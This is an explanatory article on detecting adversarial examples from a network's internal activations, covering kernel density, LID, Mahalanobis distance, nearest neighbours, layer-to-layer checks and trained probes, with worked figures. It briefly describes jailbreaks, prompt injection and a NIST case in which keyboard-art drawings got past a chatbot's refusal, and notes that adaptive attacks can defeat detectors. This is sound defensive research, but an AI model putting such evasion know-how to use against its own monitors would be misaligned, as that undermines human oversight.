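# Using a neural network's internal activations to detect adversarial examples and guide security testing

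## Activations, adversarial examples and the two uses of internal signals

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers each layer produces are called activations. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a network give a wrong output. Researchers discovered this weakness in deep image classifiers in 2013 and have since looked for traces of the manipulation in the activations. They use activations to detect manipulated inputs while a network is in use and to choose test inputs that expose its faults before release.

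### From input to activation vector

In a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, the numbers travel in one direction. A neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For a neuron with two inputs the whole calculation is:

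activation = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this step with a small network that takes two input values and has no biases. One neuron in the first layer after the input has the weights 4 and 1, and its neighbour has the weights 0 and −2. For the input (0, 1), the first neuron's sum is 4×0 + 1×1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neighbour's sum is 0×0 − 2×1 = −2, which ReLU changes to 0. The activation vector is therefore (1, 0), and the next layer takes it as input and repeats the procedure. If the original input shifts to (0.1, 1), the vector becomes (1.4, 0). The first activation rises by 0.4, four times the change in the input, while the second stays at 0.

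A layer in a working network often has hundreds or thousands of neurons, so its activation vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether single neurons or whole vectors carry the meaning. They compared the images that most strongly activated individual neurons with those that scored highest on random combinations of neurons, and found that the images in each set shared visible features. They concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole. This evidence is only suggestive because it relies on visual inspection, but it gives some reason to doubt neuron coverage, a testing measure that counts neurons one at a time.

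Text needs a network that can handle sequences. A recurrent network processes a sentence word by word and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. At step t it computes

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where xₜ is a list of numbers that stands for the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state left by the previous words, W and U are tables of weights, and f is an activation function. The weights are the same at every step. In "the service was not good", the word "good" updates a hidden state that "not" has already altered, so the final state can differ from the one that "the service was good" produces. Most current language models are transformers, which have no single running state of this kind. They compute a vector at every layer for each word or piece of a word, and researchers call these vectors hidden states as well.

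### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the network gives a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda: the network labels the original correctly and gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye. The formal definition in Huang and colleagues has three conditions. A person would give the original x and the altered input x′ the same label, the network gives them different labels, and the distance between them stays within a fixed bound:

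‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation limit, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Under the L∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single value in the input. Under the L2 norm, it is the straight-line length of the whole change. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an L∞ limit of 8/255, a standard choice for small photographs, lets every value change by up to eight levels.

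Random noise of that size rarely does harm. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", instead searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its legal range. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks trained separately on different data.

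Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to many small input changes adding up. Suppose a neuron has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m. An attacker who changes every input by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, raises the neuron's sum by ε × m × n. The increase grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. For a neuron that receives all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the sum rises by about 10.5. If the changes are random, their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

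The same reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack on whole networks. It computes how a small change in each input value would affect the network's error, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

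Developers can train a network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant, but the protection is partial and the network becomes less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 such networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust network in the catalogue labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Under a standard set of attacks with the 8/255 limit, its accuracy falls to 75.28%. The lower accuracy on unaltered images and the remaining errors under attack are one reason to consider keeping the ordinary network and trying to reject suspicious inputs.

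Text has no direct counterpart to the perturbation limit, since a word cannot change by 3%. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a case in which users drew a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refused prompts containing the plain word but answered those containing the drawing, although the meaning was the same. Many attacks on language models do not start from a harmless original. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt intended to get round the restrictions on a model's output. Prompt injection exploits applications that combine untrusted text, such as a web page, with the designer's instructions. Both are attack prompts, meaning text inputs written to make a language model break its rules. A detector for them has to work without a similar harmless version for comparison.

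### Detection in use and testing before release

A detector runs alongside the network and flags inputs that appear adversarial. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes detectors from defences that try to make the network classify the altered input correctly. A detector has a narrower job, because the operator can refuse a flagged input or pass it to a person without knowing the right label. Testing takes place earlier, when the developer's team makes or selects inputs, runs them and looks for wrong outputs, so that it can repair the network or decide against releasing it. In coverage-guided testing, the team starts from a set of seed inputs, alters them repeatedly, and uses the activations to judge which altered inputs have exercised behaviour that earlier tests missed (Guo, Tao and colleagues, *Coverage-Guided Testing for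 Deep Learning Models*, 2025).

Both uses require access to the model's activations, which an ordinary customer of a hosted model lacks. The customer sends inputs and gets back only labels, scores or text. To run a detector, the operator must read the activations of the chosen layers for every incoming input, quickly enough not to delay the service. The operator also needs activations from normal inputs for comparison and, for some detectors, known adversarial examples. A testing team can work more slowly, but it must run the model on very large numbers of inputs and record the activations each time. Methods that compute which change to an input would raise a given activation also need the model's weights.

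Attackers also differ in their access. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when they have little or none beyond what they learn by submitting inputs and seeing the results. Black-box access is often enough to fool an undefended classifier; according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The operator has the advantage of seeing the activations, which a black-box attacker cannot. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights, and an attacker who also knows how the detector works can then design an adaptive attack to defeat both the classifier and the detector.

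### The missing test oracle

A tester needs to know the correct outputs, though a detector can run without them. The source of those correct outputs is called a test oracle. In ordinary software, a specification usually determines what a program should return. For a network that labels photographs, the correct label is the one a competent person would give, and a newly generated test image doesn't have one yet. People can serve as the oracle, but Guo and colleagues point out that large volumes of correctly labelled data are costly and laborious to obtain, and a generator can produce new images far faster than anyone can label them.

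Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a relation between outputs. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) explains it with the rule sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.4 can still run a sine program on 0.4 and π − 0.4, and any difference between the outputs beyond rounding error reveals a bug. For neural networks, the relation usually comes from a transformation that preserves the input's meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) lists several for models that analyse source code, including renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. These changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so a model that classified the original as free of security holes should classify the new version the same way. Huang and colleagues describe a driving controller that steered left instead of right after researchers added rain to the scene. The researchers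 didn't need to know the ideal steering angle to recognise the error, because a human driver would have taken the same turn in either weather.

The perturbation limit provides the same kind of oracle. If an image lies within a small distance of another image whose label is known, the tester assumes that both have the same label. If the network labels the new image differently, that image is an adversarial example in the formal sense, even though no adversary created it.

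Such oracles have two weaknesses. They detect only inconsistency, so a network that gives the same wrong label to both versions passes. They also depend on the tester being right that the transformation leaves the correct output unchanged. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, for example, and thick enough fog should change how a car drives.

### Measuring how well a detector works

Most detectors output a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an input raises an alarm. The true-positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of adversarial inputs that raise an alarm, where TP counts the adversarial inputs flagged and FN those missed. The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm, where FP counts the clean inputs flagged and TN those let through. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

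The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a proof. Suppose three adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversarial input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

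A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 95 adversarial inputs and 495 clean ones, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. With a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be 99 false alarms and just under half of all alarms would be correct. At 0.1%, about 91% would be correct.

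Stefan Axelsson described this trap in 2000 for systems that watch computer networks for intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning systems for that task still had false-alarm rates on the order of one in a hundred harmless events. Because of this problem, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting both precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the true-positive rate). It also advises computing the area under the curve only up to a false-positive rate that an operator could tolerate.

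Few figures exist for how often attacks occur in practice. NIST cites a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, or about 2%. Because this share covers only the uncertain samples, it is a poor estimate of the rate across all traffic. The attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and did not use the kind of optimisation that most laboratory tests rely on, so a detector's score against laboratory attacks may be a poor guide to its performance on such pages.

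### Memorization

Activations can also give clues about a network's training data. A model has memorized particular training data if it stores the data in a way that lets someone reproduce or recognise it. Suppose a company trains a phone keyboard on its customers' messages. If one person types "the door code is" and the keyboard suggests another customer's actual code, the model has memorized that message. A keyboard that had learned only general language patterns would suggest something common. Training data extraction means getting a model to output memorized text. Membership inference means only determining whether a given record was in the training data, so it can succeed even if the model never reproduces the record. In both cases, the input may be an ordinary sentence.

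## Measuring how far an input's activations lie from those of normal data

Many detectors treat an adversarial example as an outlier. The operator runs the network on clean data, usually its training images, records the activation vectors of one or more layers, and builds a statistical model of normal activations. For each new input, the detector measures how far the activations deviate from this model and raises an alarm when the deviation passes a threshold. Some models fit a simple distribution to the clean vectors, such as a multidimensional bell curve. Others store the clean vectors and look up those nearest to the new one.

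Researchers expect adversarial examples to lie away from normal data because natural images are rare among all possible images. Pixel values picked at random almost always look like static. Researchers therefore picture natural images as lying on a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of possible images. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that an adversarial change to a picture of a cat does not make it a picture of a dog, so the change must push the image off the surface. This is an assumption, and they described a case in which it helps little, because the altered image may lie so near the normal images of its new class that a distance measure can hardly separate them.

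Distances between raw pixels are of little use for detection because an adversarial image is designed to lie close to its harmless original. As the image passes through the layers, the small difference grows until it changes the label. If the network labels an altered image of a cat "dog", the image's activations in the last layers lie near those of dog images, and the detector checks how closely they match the activations of ordinary dog images.

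Most of the experiments use the same few attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of the same kind, and can stop at the first wrong label or continue well beyond it. DeepFool treats the network as roughly linear and looks for a very small change that moves the image across the boundary between two classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) solves an optimisation problem that balances keeping the change small against making the network misclassify the image. JSMA changes a small number of pixels by a large amount. Besides CIFAR-10, the usual test datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and ImageNet (larger photographs of many kinds of object).

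### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues measured how crowded the neighbourhood of an input is. They took the activation vector φ(x) of the last hidden layer and compared it with the vectors of all training images in the class that the network predicts:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Each training image xᵢ adds a number between 0 and 1 to the input's density, and this number shrinks quickly with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and the class has only two training images. An input at distances 1 and 2 from them has a density of e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴, or about 0.39. At distances 3 and 4, the density is about 0.00012, which is about 3,000 times lower. The detector flags an input if its density falls below a threshold. Software testers use a related score, surprise adequacy, to choose test inputs.

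The bandwidth σ sets how far each training image's influence reaches. If it is too small, the density drops to almost nothing in the gaps between training images, and normal inputs that fall there raise false alarms. If it is too large, the density is high nearly everywhere and adversarial inputs go undetected. The right value depends on the data. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tuned the bandwidth for the same method and chose 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

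Feinman and colleagues followed a few digits through the steps of BIM. The density with respect to the true class fell, the density with respect to the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the label changed. They also found that on CIFAR-10, 92.4% of C&W images had a lower density than their originals, but only 70.1% of FGSM images did. Detecting altered images is harder than making this comparison, because a detector has no access to the original and must use one threshold for all images.

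When Ma, Li and colleagues tested density alone on CIFAR-10, it performed poorly against two of the simplest attacks in the set. Its AUROC was 0.65 against FGSM and 0.68 against BIM when BIM stopped at the first wrong label. It reached 0.99 when BIM continued past that label, and 0.91 against C&W.

Feinman and colleagues obtained better results by combining density with a dropout score, which measures how much the output varies when random neurons are switched off. Across all attacks, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on SVHN and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The non-adversarial test images included some with random noise about as large as the adversarial changes, so a detector that reacted to any disturbance would have scored badly. They combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability.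 They described the method as independent of the attack, but they learned the weights using adversarial examples from every attack in the test.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues constructed an example in which density cannot distinguish an adversarial point from a normal one. Both points had 50 nearby neighbours, the same average distance to them and a kernel density of 0.92. But the normal point's neighbours lay along a narrow band, while the adversarial point's neighbours spread out in more directions.

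Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is a measure of this arrangement. It depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are scattered evenly over a flat sheet, a circle of twice the radius contains four times as many of them. In a solid block, a ball of twice the radius contains eight times as many. The number of dimensions follows from the growth:

m = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

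Here V₁ and V₂ are the areas or volumes within the radii r₁ and r₂. For the sheet, ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, and for the block, ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. Real data don't spread so evenly, so the result is usually not a whole number. In practice Ma, Li and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between an input and its k nearest neighbours, in order from the nearest to the farthest:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

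If an input has three neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the logarithms of those distances are −1.61, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.77, and the LID is −1 divided by that average, or about 1.3. If the distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the average is −0.11 and the LID is about 9.1. A high LID means that most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, as they would be in a space with many dimensions. LID doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are, because the formula uses only ratios of distances and multiplying every distance by ten leaves the result unchanged.

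Ma, Li and colleagues argued that adversarial examples should have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Normal images of one class vary in relatively few ways, so their neighbours lie along a low-dimensional surface. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it can move the image in directions in which normal images don't vary. The altered image also tends to have neighbours from several classes, which together span more dimensions than any single class. In an example they constructed, the LID was about 4.4 for the adversarial point and 1.5 for the normal one.

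The detector computes a separate LID value at every layer from the distances between an input's activation vector and those of clean training images. Searching the whole training set would be slow, so it uses the 20 nearest images (30 for SVHN) in a random batch of 100. A logistic regression, trained with adversarial images as positives and both normal and randomly disturbed images as negatives, combines the values from all layers. On CIFAR-10, values from the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, separated the groups poorly. The later, fully connected layers did better, and the output layer did best.

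When detectors were trained and tested on the same attack, LID beat density on every attack and dataset tested. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.99 against C&W, 0.96 against JSMA and 0.82 against FGSM. The FGSM result is much better than the 0.65 for density alone, but given one clean and one adversarial input, the detector would still rate the clean one as more likely to be adversarial nearly one time in five.

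### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID, as these researchers used them, rely on straight-line distance, which treats every direction in activation space alike. Clean activations often vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. A deviation of 2 may be ordinary in the first direction and extraordinary in the second. The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account:

D²(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

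In this formula, f(x) is the activation vector, μ is the mean of the clean vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how pairs of activations vary together. If the activations vary independently, the formula reduces to the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that activation's variance.

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations on clean inputs have mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no covariance. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a straight-line distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, while the second is four standard deviations away. A detector with a squared-distance threshold of, say, 9 would flag only the second point.

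Covariance also affects the distance. Suppose both activations have a variance of 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) follows this pattern and has a squared distance of about 1.05, while the point (1, −1) breaks it and has a squared distance of 20. Neither activation is unusual by itself, so a detector that checked one neuron at a time would miss the second point.

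*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to the activations of image classifiers. Lee and colleagues computed a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then measured the distance from a new input's activations to the nearest class mean. The method assumes that the activations of each class form a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. They based this assumption on the known result that if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form that a standard classifier's final layer computes. But activations with a different distribution can produce the same final layer, so they also tested the assumption. They assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, which was about as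 accurate as using the network's own output. This supports the choice of class means, but it is weaker evidence that a Gaussian describes the rare, distant points on which a detector depends.

For each input, the full detector works as follows:

1. At each chosen layer, average the activations of every channel over the image, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Find the class mean with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.
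3. Change the input by a small fixed step in the direction that reduces this distance, and run it through the network again.
4. Compute the smallest distance for the changed input and use its negative as the layer's confidence score.
5. Multiply each layer's score by a weight and add up the results. A low total raises an alarm.

The third step resembles FGSM in reverse, because it makes the input look more normal. Lee and colleagues found that it widened the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. They tested the effects of this step and of using several layers on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the outliers. The last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.939. Adding the step raised it to 0.983, using all the layers without the step gave 0.984, and combining both gave 0.991. The house numbers differ from the network's training data but weren't crafted to fool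 it, so these figures don't show how well the method detects attacks. The step also requires more computation, since the operator must compute gradients and rerun the input for each layer.

For adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues learned the layer weights with logistic regression, as Ma, Li and colleagues had done for LID. They used a tenth of the test images for fitting and the rest for evaluation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, a widely used image classifier, the AUROC was above 0.99 for FGSM and BIM, 0.96 for C&W and 0.92 for DeepFool. The method beat LID in most of their comparisons, but with DenseNet, another image classifier, LID did slightly better against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.83.

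The distance can be used on text as well as images. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses it to flag attack prompts to a language model when the internal features they produce lie far from those of legitimate prompts.

### Nearest neighbours at every layer

A detector can also do without a formula for the shape of the clean data. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel stored the activations of the training images at every layer, together with their labels. For a new input they looked up the 75 nearest training images at each layer and collected their labels. If the network calls an input a stop sign, most of these neighbours should be stop signs too. The nonconformity of a candidate label j is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

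α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x whose label is not j

A raw count is hard to interpret, because even normal images have some neighbours from other classes. Papernot and McDaniel therefore set aside a calibration set of 750 to 850 labelled images that the network had not seen in training, and computed the count for the correct label of each. The score of a candidate label is the share of calibration images with a count at least as high:

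p(x, j) = (calibration images with α ≥ α(x, j)) / (all calibration images)

Suppose the method examines four layers, which gives 300 neighbours, and 30 of them disagree with the label "stop sign". If 600 of 750 calibration images have 30 or more disagreeing neighbours, the label's score is 0.8. An altered sign might have 150 disagreeing neighbours even for the label with the fewest. If only 15 calibration images have 150 or more, the score is 0.02. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility.

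This construction gives the operator some control over false alarms. If the detector flags inputs with a credibility below 0.05, it will flag at most about 5% of normal inputs, as long as those inputs resemble the calibration images. This guarantee weakens if the normal inputs change, for example when a camera is replaced, and it doesn't cover the share of attacks caught.

Papernot and McDaniel tested how often nearest-neighbour prediction recovered an adversarial image's true label. On a collection of German traffic signs, C&W reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 3.0%, and nearest-neighbour prediction raised it to 74.5%. Against BIM, accuracy rose only from 6.5% to 13.6%. The difference fits the way the attacks work. In the early layers, an adversarial image's neighbours still tend to belong to its original class. C&W, in the setting used here, stopped after a small change and left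 many of these neighbours in place. With BIM, more of the neighbours came from the wrong class, and the researchers suspected that BIM's changes include real features of that class.

Low accuracy matters less if the credibility is also low, because the operator can then reject the prediction. On the traffic signs, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5, while the network itself often assigned more than 90% probability to a wrong label under FGSM and BIM. However, an alarm threshold of 0.5 could also flag up to about half of the normal inputs. Accuracy on clean images was 93.6% with the neighbours and 93.4% without them.

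The main practical drawback is that the operator must store activation vectors for the training set at every layer and search them for each input. Early layers in these networks have tens of thousands of activations, so Papernot and McDaniel used a hashing technique that finds likely neighbours without comparing the input with every stored vector.

### Checking one layer against the next

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* combines the neighbours from all layers into one count, which discards the order of the layers. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (Katzir and Elovici, 2018) bases its detector on that order. A cat image altered to be classified as a dog should resemble other cats in the early layers and dogs in the late ones. The apparent class of a normal image also changes between layers, but mostly in the early ones, before the network has separated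 the classes.

For each layer, Katzir and Elovici reduced the activations to at most 100 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They then used the input's five nearest neighbours to assign it a label at that layer, giving a sequence of labels across the network. From normal images they estimated the probability qᵢ that the label changes between layer i − 1 and layer i. The log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of log qᵢ for each step where the label changes and log(1 − qᵢ) for each step where it stays the same. They flagged inputs whose sequences had a low log-likelihood.

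Suppose a network has four layers, and the probabilities that the predicted class changes from one layer to the next are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01. A normal image of a cat might produce the sequence dog, cat, cat, cat, whose likelihood is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.36. An altered image of a cat might produce cat, cat, cat, dog, whose likelihood is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Both sequences contain one change, but the sequence with the later change is about 66 times less likely. For simplicity, the calculation treats the steps as independent.

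Against C&W, the only attack tested, the AUROC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. The paper's abstract gives 0.95 for CIFAR-10, but that figure counts only images the network classifies correctly when unaltered. An operator can't remove misclassified images in advance, so 0.92 is the better guide. Images that the network misclassifies without any attack also tend to change label late. They made up 6.3% of all images but 30 to 40% of the false alarms. These false alarms still warn the operator that the output may be wrong.

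Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, combined a check on each layer with a check between neighbouring layers. They borrowed the idea of an invariant from software security, where it means a condition that should hold whenever a program runs correctly. In a network the conditions are statistical, and they used two kinds:

- The value invariant describes the normal activations of a single layer.
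- The provenance invariant describes how the activity in one layer normally leads to the activity in the next.

For each value invariant, they trained a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around examples of one kind. Here those examples were clean activations, so training needed no adversarial examples. The provenance invariant involves pairs of neighbouring layers, which had too many activations to use directly. One layer in their experiments had 802,816 neurons, so a pair of that size would have more than 1.6 million activations. They instead attached a small classifier to each layer and trained it to predict the image's label from that layer alone, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For a task with ten classes, two neighbouring layers then produce only 20 numbers, and another one-class support vector machine learns which combinations of these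 numbers are normal.

In an example from Ma, Liu and colleagues, the classifier at an early layer may predict "bat" and the one at the next layer "bird", since both animals have wings. A change from "dog" to "bird" would be very rare in clean data, so it would be evidence that the input is adversarial. A final one-class machine combines the results of all the checks into a decision.

The value invariants detected FGSM more easily, because its many small pixel changes shift the activation values in the first layers. The provenance invariants were better at detecting attacks that change a few pixels strongly, which left most values in a layer normal but activated unusual combinations of neurons in later layers. Using both kinds of invariant gave the most consistent results.

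The evaluation covered 11 attacks and 13 networks, and its inputs included photographs from ImageNet, image patches that trigger a fault planted in the network beforehand, and simulated dirt on a camera lens. Ma, Liu and colleagues reported detection and false-positive rates instead of AUROC. On MNIST they detected every adversarial example from the attacks that follow the network's gradients, with false-positive rates of at most 3.8%. On CIFAR-10 they detected more than 90% of the adversarial examples from each attack, with false-positive rates of about 4%. Most detection rates on ImageNet also exceeded 90%, but the false-positive rate on clean images ranged from 7.2% to 14.6% in the tests with gradient-based attacks.

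Those rates would be hard to accept in deployment. If one input in a hundred is adversarial, only about 6% of alarms would be correct at a false-positive rate of 14.6%, even if the detector caught every attack. The extra running time from the checks was more acceptable, at less than 10% on the small datasets and less than 30% on ImageNet.

### Known attacks, unseen attacks and fair comparison

Detectors in this family need different amounts of knowledge about attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a common division between supervised detectors, which use adversarial examples in training, and unsupervised ones, which use only normal data. The LID and Mahalanobis detectors model clean activations but learn their layer weights from known attacks, so they were supervised in these experiments. *NIC* and *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* fit their scores to clean data alone. Katzir and Elovici also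 built their likelihoods from clean images, but they used C&W examples to choose the alarm threshold. That choice doesn't affect their AUROC, which covers all thresholds, but it would affect the error rates of a working detector.

To test detection of new attacks, Lee and colleagues fitted each detector's weights and settings on FGSM examples only and then ran it on other attacks. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with ResNet. "Known" means that the detector was fitted on examples of the same attack, and "unseen" means that it was fitted only on FGSM.

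| Detector | BIM, known | BIM, unseen | DeepFool, known | DeepFool, unseen | C&W, known | C&W, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with output confidence | 0.823 | 0.162 | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| LID | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.719 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell only slightly on BIM and C&W, but it fell from 0.916 to 0.781 on DeepFool. The drop was larger on SVHN, from 0.957 to 0.722. LID had a similar weakness. Its AUROC for BIM fell from 0.969 to 0.558 on CIFAR-100, a version of the small-photograph task with 100 classes.

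The value of 0.162 for kernel density is far below chance, so the detector usually ranked BIM images as more normal than clean ones. This version combined density with the network's confidence in its output, not with the dropout score. The low value probably arose because BIM pushes images deep into the wrong class, which produces very confident outputs, and high confidence counted as a sign of normality under the weights learned from FGSM. The fitting step caused the problem, since the same two measurements gave 0.823 when the weights were learned from BIM examples.

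Even the unseen attacks in this test closely resembled the known one, since all of them compute their changes from the gradients of the network under attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, instead crafted adversarial examples on one network and used them against another. An attacker without access to the model's weights would naturally work this way, and wouldn't need to know that a detector exists. LID was ineffective at detecting these examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper also reports that LID's performance depended on the attack's confidence setting, which controls how strongly the altered image must favour the wrong class.

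Figures from separate papers are also hard to compare. Ma, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 for LID against C&W on CIFAR-10, while Lee and colleagues measured 0.82 for the same attack and dataset. The first group used a 12-layer classifier with 84.6% accuracy on clean images, and the second used a 34-layer ResNet. Differences in the attack's settings may also have contributed to the gap. The 0.17 difference between the two LID results is larger than the 0.14 by which the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in Lee and colleagues' test.

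To compare detectors under common conditions, Aldahdooh and colleagues (2021) ran eight of them on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks included white-box, black-box and grey-box ones. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the training data but not the network's design, so they build a substitute network to attack. This setting covers the kind of transfer between networks that defeated LID in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Aldahdooh and colleagues also released their testing software so that others can run new detectors against the same attacks.

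## Classifiers trained on activations, from image networks to language models

The LID and Mahalanobis detectors contained a small trained classifier, but its input was only one score per layer. A developer can instead give a classifier the activations themselves. The developer runs normal inputs and attacks through the network, records and labels the activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. This approach doesn't require assumptions about how normal data is distributed, but it needs examples of attacks, and the classifier may fail on attacks that differ from them. Researchers first built such detectors for image classifiers. Google now uses a version for language models, called a probe, to screen prompts sent to its Gemini models.

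### A detector attached to an image classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to one layer of an image classifier. It takes that layer's activations and outputs p, the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. They built it in four steps:

1. Train the image classifier on ordinary images.
2. Use one attack method to make an adversarial version of every training image.
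3. Freeze the classifier's weights, so that its labels stay the same.
4. Train the detector on the activations of both sets, with the label 0 for originals and 1 for altered images.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for an adversarial image and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. For an adversarial image, the loss is about 0.1 if the detector gives a p of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gives a p of 0.1.

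On CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer ResNet that labelled 91.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Half of the images in the detector's test were originals and half were altered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time against attacks that pushed it below 10%. The detector worked best when attached to a middle layer for FGSM and BIM, and to a later layer for DeepFool.

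Metzen and colleagues repeated the test on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Detection accuracy was at least 85% in every setting except one. A detector trained on a weak version of BIM that limits the L2 distance did no better than chance, but one trained on a stronger version of that attack recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the first detector had not learned.

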